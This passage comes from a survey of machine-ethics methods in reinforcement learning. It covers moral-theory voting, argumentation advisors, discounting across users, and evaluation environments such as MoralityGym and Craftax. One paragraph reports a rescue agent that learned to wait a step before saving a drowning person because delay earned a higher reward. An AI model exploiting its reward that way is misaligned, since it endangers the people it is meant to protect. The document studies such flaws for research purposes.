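A designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right can have the agent choose actions by a vote among several theories. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the theories' scores have no common unit. If an agent adds up the scores, weighted by its credence in each theory, then expressing one theory's scores in millionths of a unit gives that theory a million times too much influence. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose "proportional say", under which a theory's influence depends on the agent's credence in it and not on the scale of its scores.

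The first method is Nash voting. Each theory is represented by a learning agent with a fixed budget of votes per run, which it can use for or against any action at any step. The main agent multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The voting agents learn to vote by competing with each other.

Their second method, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics. It computes each theory's votes from its estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of how good action $a$ is in state $s$, given what the agent will do later. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

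$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how widely its estimates spread around that average across the situations the agent meets.

They tested both methods on grid versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop it, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed. Deontology, as modelled here, counts only harm that the agent causes, and regards pushing as much worse than switching. Suppose that $X$ is 10, that both theories have a credence of one half, and that this is the only decision the agent ever faces. The votes are then:

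| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | -1 | -4 | 0.83 | -1.37 | -0.27 |
| Switch | -2 | -1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | -10 | 0 | -1.41 | 0.98 | -0.21 |

Switching wins even though neither theory ranks it first. In the experiments, variance voting chose this compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did, because the theory with the higher credence used its whole voting budget on its top-ranked option and won.

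The stakes also had no effect on Nash voting in the classic version, where the only choice is whether to switch the trolley to a track with one person. The theory with the higher credence prevailed however many people were on the main track. When each run contained two such decisions, and the number of lives in the second was not known in advance, the theories saved some of their budget and the stakes began to matter. Training was often unstable, though.

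Variance voting has a different flaw, in that adding an option neither theory favors can change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the classic trolley problem, scored at -300 under utilitarianism and -10 under deontology. Pressing it is never the best choice under either theory, yet its presence often changed the outcome from switching to doing nothing. If the agent faces only this decision, with ten people on the main track, it switches at a utilitarian credence just above 50% without the button. With the button, the threshold rises to about 77%, because most of utilitarianism's voting influence goes toward opposing doomsday.

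Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore don't recommend one method for all purposes.

The same arithmetic can settle the choice of route if the three requirements replace the theories. With equal influence, the totals are -0.12 for speeding, -0.43 for the shortcut and 0.54 for the main road, so the main road wins. If the user requirement gets twice the influence of each of the others, speeding wins with 1.02. Variance voting thus trades the requirements off against each other at rates that depend partly on the spread of the scores. It can't represent the belief that pushing the man is never permissible, because -4 is a finite score that other votes can outweigh.

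### Settling conflicts by argument

Votes take everyone's opinion as given, but some conflicts disappear when the parties hear each other's reasons. The Jiminy advisor, the system from which Alcaraz took his stakeholder models, looks for agreements of this kind. In an early version, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The stakeholders supply these arguments:

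- The parents argue that bad behaviour is for them to deal with, and that the house should not call the police once it has told them.
- The law's argument is that a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, and that the police should know.
- The manufacturer argues that it should protect its customers' privacy and not report them unless the law requires it.
- The child argues that smoking for medical purposes isn't illegal.

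The house has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. Two internally consistent sets of arguments can then stand. One contains the law's argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's.

The system chooses between the sets by comparing the values behind each. Liao and colleagues assume an order with legality at the top, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. Under a "democratic" comparison, a set wins if, for every value in the other set, it has one at least as important. The law's set wins because it includes legality, which nothing outranks, so the house calls the police. Under an "elitist" comparison, the two sets tie because both include health, the lowest value. If privacy were at the top, the house would not call the police under the democratic comparison. The argument rules out the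 child's excuse, but the remaining choice depends on the value order that someone supplied.

The later version does more before it resorts to a ranking. Liao, Pardo and colleagues outline four levels in a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, and the system moves to the next level only if a dilemma remains:

1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one debate.
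3. It combines their norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder is most competent in the given context.

The third level could matter in the smart home. The manufacturer's norm has an exception for what the law requires, and the law's norms contain such a requirement. Together they would remove the manufacturer's objection, so only the parents would still disagree with the law.

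In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) reject majority rule as a way to settle moral questions. Alcaraz also objects that stakeholders who only vote can't share a relevant argument that might have changed the others' minds. In the car example, the school's model could include the fact that the children go home at three. The argument against the shortcut would then fail at midnight, and the passenger could take it without harming anyone, but a vote on the original scores would not take this into account.

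The approach is limited because stakeholders have to foresee which situations will be morally sensitive, and two recommendations may remain equally justified. Alcaraz points out that stakeholders also have to disclose their reasoning, which others can use against them, so they may supply as little as possible. The approach also takes the competence rules at the fourth level as given. The advisor can explain how it settles conflicts and reduce the number that need a ranking, but the remaining ones still depend on whoever wrote those rules.

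### Parties who discount the future differently

Even parties who agree on fixed weights can run into trouble if some are more patient than others. Pitis demonstrates this with a person torn between work and play, and notes that a household robot serving a couple, Alice and Bob, may face the same problem. Suppose the robot can help one of them each day. Alice gets 0.5 points from a day of help and has a discount factor of 0.5, so help tomorrow is worth half as much to her as help today. Bob gets 0.3 points and has a discount factor of 0.9. The robot gives their values equal weight:

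| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Help Alice every day | 0.5 / (1 - 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Help Bob every day | 0.3 / (1 - 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Help Alice today, then always Bob | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Help Alice for two days, then always Bob | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The third plan is best, so the robot helps Alice today and intends to help Bob from tomorrow on. Seen from today, helping Alice tomorrow is worth 0.25 and helping Bob is worth 0.27. But the next day, helping Alice is worth 0.5 again and helping Bob 0.3, and the robot faces the same table as before. It postpones Bob's turn every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

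Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this in general. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the values to Alice and Bob of what happens from tomorrow on, $w_A$ and $w_B$ their weights, and $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ their discount factors. Today the robot values the future at the left-hand side below. If it is to want tomorrow what it plans today, this must equal tomorrow's weighted sum, discounted by some common factor $\gamma$:

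$$w_A \gamma_A V_A + w_B \gamma_B V_B = \gamma\,(w_A V_A + w_B V_B)$$

This holds for all $V_A$ and $V_B$ only if both discount factors equal $\gamma$. If the two factors differ, an agent whose rewards depend only on the current state and action can't both satisfy the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem and keep to its plans.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. On the second day, Alice has a weight of 0.5 and Bob has a weight of 0.9, so helping her is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and helping him is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The robot now helps Bob, as it planned, and has to remember only one extra number per person.

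This makes the robot consistent but hardly fair. After ten days Alice's weight is less than 0.3% of Bob's, and the first day's preferences determine all later choices. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and suggests "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually reduces the influence of old weights and mixes in current ones. In one of his examples, the preference for daily play changes over ten steps into a preference for playing once every ten steps. An agent that keeps 90% of the old weights at each step scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.2 by the first day's preferences, and still adopts the new pattern. An agent that keeps none scores 2.635.

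Ranking the parties is a cruder way to avoid the inconsistency. If Bob always came first, the robot would help him every day and never change its plan, but Alice would get nothing. For agents that trade off the parties' interests, the result matters whenever those parties care about different timescales. For example, a passenger in an emergency cares about the next ten minutes, while people who live beside the road care about years of traffic.

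### Who may set the ranking

All these procedures need an outside input: trade-off rates between objectives, credences, a ranking of values or a rule about who is competent. Liao and colleagues argue that no stakeholder should supply it alone, because the result would favour that stakeholder's interests over everyone else's. There are still four serious candidates for supplying it.

The user knows things that nobody else does, such as how ill she feels, and has to live with the car's decision. People also won't buy a machine that works against them. Liao and colleagues say that few would want a device that reports its owner's every offence, or a car that might sacrifice their children. But a user who sets the whole ranking can put herself first, leaving the people by the school unprotected. The adversarial user who wanted vases broken failed only because all the learned rewards penalised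 breaking them.

Designers could rank the requirements, since they understand what the agent can and can't do, can test a ranking before anyone gets hurt, and may be liable afterwards. They often do so already. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) found that most of the papers it reviewed build in ethics by changing the reward or the policy, and that a majority don't explicitly state their ethical specification. The main objection to leaving the ranking to designers is that users and bystanders can't contest a ranking they can't see. A company also has an interest in pleasing the customer who pays.

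The law applies equally to all passengers, and people can read it, challenge it in court and change it through a public procedure. Strangers can rely on it without knowing whose car is coming. However, legislators wrote most of it for people, expecting that the authorities would not prosecute every violation. A machine that never breaks a minor rule may therefore follow the law more strictly than anyone intended. The law also has gaps, and it does not prohibit the shortcut.

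Those affected have the strongest moral claim in one respect, because they are made worse off for someone else's benefit without having agreed to it. A ranking they could not reasonably accept is hard to defend to them. But they are too many and too varied to consult during an emergency, and if each had a veto, no car could be on the road. Someone has to represent them, and Ecoffet and Lehman mention surveying stakeholders as one way to set credences.

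These claims concern different parts of the decision, so it makes sense to divide the authority. A legislature can decide which wrongs no benefit can justify, after hearing from the people who would suffer them. Users can set the trade-offs that affect mainly themselves, and designers can publish the rest so that others can dispute them. For the passenger with the allergic reaction, the council might close the shortcut when school ends, and the law might excuse speeding in an emergency. That would leave the bypass and the main road, with a loss of 2 to other drivers still to be weighed. She shouldn't be the only one to weigh it, so the exception would have to specify how much danger to others an emergency excuses.

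## Which methods meet which requirements

An agent can balance the four requirements only if it can meet each of them in the first place. In their 2024 review, Deschamps and colleagues credited 13 methods with the requirements they meet:

| Methods | User | Adaptivity | Norms | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned network, Natarajan and Tadepalli's stored policies, Q-steering | ✓ | ✓ | | |
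| Ethical embedding for several agents | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| GUTS, MORAL, DWPI, QSOM-MORL | ✓ | | | |
| Ethical embedding for one agent, thresholded ordering for low-impact agents | | | ✓ | |
| MO-MIX, reward shaping, moral rewards | | | | ✓ |

No method meets more than two of the four requirements. Seven methods meet the user requirement, four meet the requirement for other agents, and three each meet the requirements for adaptivity and norms. Only two of the six possible pairs of requirements occur together in any method.

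### What a tick should mean

A tick shows that a method is relevant to a requirement, but not how well the method meets it. A more useful entry would give the source of the information the agent needs and the evidence that the method works. People can supply the information directly, for example as a list of weights, or the agent can infer it from their answers and behaviour. The evidence can be a theorem or an experiment, though some proposals have none yet.

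The source of a method's rewards and the type of evidence supporting the method vary independently. In ethical embedding for several agents, designers supply the ethical rewards, and Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) support the method with a theorem. MORAL infers most of its rewards from demonstrations, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

A theorem holds only under its conditions, so it isn't always worth more than an experiment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies ethical embedding to a simulated rescue. The algorithm returned an ethical weight of 0.53 when every run began in the same state, but the agent that trained from random starting states had a weight of 3.45. A proof that 0.53 is enough for the fixed start doesn't guarantee that it is enough for other starting states.

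Some of the 2024 ticks look doubtful by this standard. The conditioned network counts as user-centred, although its users have to state numerical weights. The experiments tested how well it adapts to new weights, but not whether people can choose sensible ones. The table also omits Envelope, PG-MORL and PD-MORL, three later algorithms that the review describes and that keep the same general structure. If accepting weights is enough for a user tick, the table should include these algorithms and give them one as well.

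MORAL, by contrast, gets too little credit in the table, which lists it only as serving the user. Peschl and colleagues say that it also learns social norms from expert demonstrations. One reason to withhold a norm entry is that MORAL learns norms as rewards, which other rewards can outweigh, as the broken vases showed. It also can't represent a deadline or a duty that follows a breach. However, the review credits thresholded ordering for low-impact agents with norms, citing its strong empirical results, even though it calls that method bottom-up, with no built-in rules. MORAL has such results as well, so it should also get a norm entry, with its limits noted.

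The table is also inconsistent about agents with a single reward. It includes moral rewards but leaves out QSOM, which the review discusses both as a multi-agent algorithm and as one that copes with changing rewards. QSOM would have been the only method in the table to meet both the adaptivity and the other-agents requirements.

### Evidence from real users

In a talk in French, *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, Chaput (2025) reported on a questionnaire about the usability of QSOM-MORL, the algorithm that asks its user to settle dilemmas. Respondents configured the system and then used a mock-up in four situations. They had trouble with the configuration, partly because there was so much to read and partly because they found it hard to put numbers on their ethical preferences outside any context. One suggested that the system infer people's preferences from their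 choices.

Chaput counted 75 answers in favour of treating situations as dilemmas, so that the user decides, and 17 against. These are counts of answers rather than people, but if each respondent gave one answer per situation, at least 23 people took part. One respondent did not trust an ethical evaluation by the machine, while another wanted it automated because they had other things to do.

The method seems to give users the required agency, but with more mental effort than the requirement allows. Respondents also wanted to edit the proposed actions. This is difficult to support because the agent estimates an action's value by assuming that it will follow its own policy afterwards.

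### An updated table

The next table grades the 2024 entries and adds later work. "No test" means that no theorem or experiment bears on that requirement. The newest entry under norms, *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), gives the agent a budget of breaches for each run.

| Method | User | Adaptivity | Norms | Other agents |
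|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned network, stored policies, Q-steering | Supplied, no test: users must state what they want | Supplied, experiment: they reuse what they have learned | | |
| GUTS, DWPI | Inferred, experiment: from answers or demonstrations | | | |
| MORAL | Inferred, experiment: from a few dozen answers | | Inferred, experiment: other rewards can outweigh the norms | |
| QSOM-MORL | Supplied, experiment: users settle dilemmas | | | |
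| QSOM | | Supplied, experiment: the reward changes without warning | | Supplied, experiment: equity is part of the reward |
| Ethical embedding, one agent | | Supplied, no test: a new ranking requires retraining | Supplied, theorem: the weights enforce the ranking | |
| Ethical embedding, several agents | | | Supplied, theorem: needs dominant ethical policies | Supplied, theorem: same condition |
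| Thresholded ordering for low impact | | | Supplied, experiment: limits side effects | |
| MO-MIX, reward shaping | | | | Supplied, experiment: coordination only |
| Moral rewards | | | | Supplied, experiment: the other player's payoff counts |
| CORE3 (2024) | | Supplied, experiment: learns new objectives | | |
| Harland and colleagues (2024) | Inferred, no test: reads reactions | Inferred, no test: changes policy after a reaction | | |
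| Zeng (2025) | Supplied, experiment: users pick favourites | | | |
| Ordered restraining bolts (2025) | | Supplied, experiment: designers switch norms on and off | Supplied, theorem: the penalties enforce the ranking | |
| Bandit with conversational queries (2026) | Supplied, theorem: limits regret | | | |
| Drago and colleagues (2026) | Inferred, theorem: shows what answers can reveal | | | |
| SVSL-P (2026) | Inferred, experiment: one policy for each group | | | |
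| Soft masking (2026) | Supplied, no test: users must state a utility function | Supplied, experiment: handles non-linear preferences | | |
| π-NoCCHIO (2026) | | | Supplied, experiment: arguments determine breaches | Supplied, no test: stakeholders argue, but only one agent learns |
| Singh and colleagues (2026) | | | Supplied, experiment: a budget for each run | |

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) also belongs in the user column, because its method infers agents' value systems rather than taking them as input.

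CORE3 fills a gap that the review pointed out. In 2024, its three authors knew of no work on reward vectors that can grow.

### Combinations that remain empty

Five of the six pairs of requirements are now met by at least one method. No method combines users with other agents, and none meets more than two requirements. MORAL is the only method that combines users with norms, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey the norms. Only one proposal has the agent infer a change in its user's preferences from the user's reactions, and it hasn't been tested in an experiment.

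Researchers can't fill these gaps simply by combining two methods. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* lists ten desirable properties of continual learners and warns that evaluating them separately doesn't show that they coexist in one agent. According to the paper, there is no known published evaluation of a single agent with all ten.

The warning also applies when an agent must handle both users and norms. The delivery robot from the discussion of penalties could earn 9 points with one breach or 7 with none, so a penalty of 2.5 kept it compliant. Suppose its designer adds a user model that doubles the weight on deliveries to match the user's preferences. The policy with one breach now scores 18 - 2.5 = 15.5 and the compliant one 14, so the robot breaks the norm. Each component works as before, but the penalty was large enough only for the old weights.

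A lexicographic learner would avoid this problem. Combining one with a preference learner seems the most promising way to serve users while following norms, but no method in the table does so.

### What makes a test environment ethical

To compare methods, researchers need to test them in the same environments. MO-Gymnasium extends Gymnasium, a widely used library for reinforcement learning, to several objectives, and MOMAland covers problems with several agents. But an environment can have several objectives without testing ethics. In deep sea treasure, for example, the submarine's bad choices harm nobody. Deschamps and colleagues suggest adapting such environments, for instance by adding a user whose preferences the agent has to learn.

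Vishwanath and colleagues found the same problem throughout the field. Many papers used grids with forbidden areas, which could just as well be about safety in general, and one trained a robot chef to cook what its owner likes. Only two of the papers they classified had moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart grids and one of financial markets. Research teams rarely shared environments, so they mostly compared their agents with agents that had no ethics, and such comparisons don't show which ethical method is better.

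An ethical test needs someone or something that the agent can wrong, and a temptation to do so. Singh and colleagues built three such tests in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and meets creatures:

- In "No Killing", the agent may not kill cows, bats or snails, although they are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- In "Sustainability", it may harvest only eight units of wood per run, fewer than an unrestricted agent usually takes.
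- In "Proportional Force", it may not kill hostile creatures that are more than five tiles away.

In each test, the wrong action earns more points. If the right action paid best, an agent with no regard for ethics would pass.

### Why a high total reward proves little

The evaluation also has to be separate from the reward for the task. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem. By default, the agent gets 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 point per step and loses 100 if it is harmed. This reward does not depend on what happens to anyone else. An agent that reaches its goal in ten steps while a trolley kills five people scores 90. If it took four extra steps to divert the trolley onto a track with three people, it would score 86.

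Rosen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate morality score. The designer ranks the norms, and each norm $N_i$ gets a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for how well the policy respects it. The overall score is the weighted average

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm has a weight of $(W+1)/\beta$, where $W$ is the sum of all lower weights and $\beta$ is the smallest difference that should count. With two norms and $\beta = 0.01$, the weights are 200 and 1.

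In one dilemma, the agent can do nothing, so that five people die, flip a switch, so that three die, or push one person to death and save the five. One norm forbids harming someone by a personal act such as a push. The other tells the agent to minimise harm, and its score is one minus the number of deaths divided by five. The formula then gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if "no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise harm" ranks first |
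|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scores order the actions as each ranking requires, but they are misleading as measures of how well an agent behaves. Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die gets 0.995 out of 1, and saving two of them adds only 0.002. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore also report the ranking and the score for each norm.

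Even when a reward includes ethical objectives, a single total doesn't show how an agent did on each moral value, according to *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of the thesis behind QSOM-MORL. An agent that scores 0.9 on well-being, 0.9 on affordability and 0 on equity has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on all three. Ghasemi and Crowley keep the reward as a vector for this reason.

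Even a reward with the right objectives can favour questionable conduct. In the simulated rescue, the study compares an agent trained with ethical embedding to an agent that reasons about its duties and puts one duty strictly before the other. The agent trained with ethical embedding learned that it could wait one step before moving towards a drowning person and still arrive in time. It also anticipated when a person on the shore would fall into the water, but turned to the rescue only after the fall. Waiting earned a higher total reward and did no harm in the simulation, whose timing the agent had learned, but a rescuer who leaves no margin at a real river may arrive too late.

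### Averages and single runs

An average over many runs can hide how breaches are distributed. Singh and colleagues compared four ways to train an agent in Craftax: fixed penalties that can end the run, a weighted sum with different weights, a limit on the average number of breaches, and a budget for each run. For a budget of $k$ breaches, they define the utility of a run as

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

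where $R$ is the game score, $v$ is the number of breaches and $\sigma$ is a function that rises steeply from 0 to 1 once the agent is within its budget. With $k = 1$ and a score of 20, a run with one breach is worth 18.95 and a run with two is worth -1.95. Because the agent maximises the average of these utilities, as under the ESR criterion, a clean run can't restore what another run lost by going over budget.

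The four methods were indistinguishable in average score and average breaches, but differed in their worst runs. With a budget of one breach and similar game scores, the worst tenth of runs averaged 1.04 breaches under the per-run budget, 1.14 under the limit on the average and 2.20 under the weighted sum. The per-run agent also observes its accumulated reward, so the researchers gave a weighted-sum agent the same information. Its runs did not show the same strict limit, which suggests that the objective, not the extra information, made the difference.

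They tested all agents in a version of the game that counted every breach but did not penalise them or end the run because of them. The game's own records would have been misleading, because they count only the first kill of each type of creature in a run.

Singh and colleagues argue, correctly, that good conduct in one run doesn't restore a creature harmed in another, but this doesn't show that an even spread of breaches is better. An agent that kills one cow in each of ten runs kills as many as an agent that kills ten cows in one run and none in the other nine. The second agent looks worse on its worst tenth of runs (10 breaches against 1) but better on the share of runs with any breach (10% against 100%). Concentration matters when breaches in the same run make each other worse, as when an agent fells a whole forest, or when one person has to bear them all. The designer should decide which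 of these applies before choosing a measure.

Rare breaches are hard to detect with any measure. Rosen and colleagues use 100 runs per evaluation by default. An agent that breaks a norm in one run out of 500 has an 82% chance of completing 100 runs without a breach. After $n$ clean runs, one can be 95% confident only that the breach rate per run is below about $3/n$. This bound is 3% after 100 runs and 0.13% after 2,400, roughly the number that Singh and colleagues used for each setting. Showing with the same confidence that a car breaks a norm on fewer than one trip in a million would require about three million clean trips.

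Counting breaches tests only the norm requirement. A test of the user requirement needs people who can say whether they understood their choice and how much effort it took. For adaptivity, the usual continual-learning metrics hardly detected agents that had stopped adapting. For other agents, evaluators have to check how each party fares, since inequality in the gathering game fell partly because both agents became poorer. Deschamps's doctoral thesis, due in November 2026, examines the difficulties of evaluating ethical alignment and includes a case study on the smart-grid simulator.

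### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the experiments behind the updated table used small simulated worlds. The newest work, by Singh and colleagues, is more ambitious, with 183 training runs of a billion steps each in a game that generates new levels. But their detector can read every creature's death directly from the game's state, which isn't possible outside a simulation.

An agent that bases its decisions on the reward it has accumulated needs access to that reward after deployment as well as during training. The title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states this requirement. For example, an agent allowed one breach per trip needs a reliable count of its breaches on every trip.

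Few real users have taken part in the studies described so far. They include the 50 participants in the job search, the two traffic experts in Amsterdam and the respondents to the questionnaire on QSOM-MORL. MORAL and SVSL-P learned only from simulated people.

Vamplew and colleagues name the alignment of large language models as one of the main applications of multi-objective methods so far. Rewarded soups and similar methods balance qualities of a text, but they don't address norms with deadlines or duties that arise after a breach. Both matter for agents that now carry out long tasks with software tools. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), on agentic AI in autonomous networks, brings MORL closer to such agents, but it represents preferences as one weight per objective and so leaves open how an agent would follow norms.

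None of the norm entries in the table comes from a test with a language-model agent. Restraining bolts, for example, depend on a program that labels what happens. For an agent that writes emails for someone, that program would have to detect reliably when an email breaks a promise or reveals a secret.
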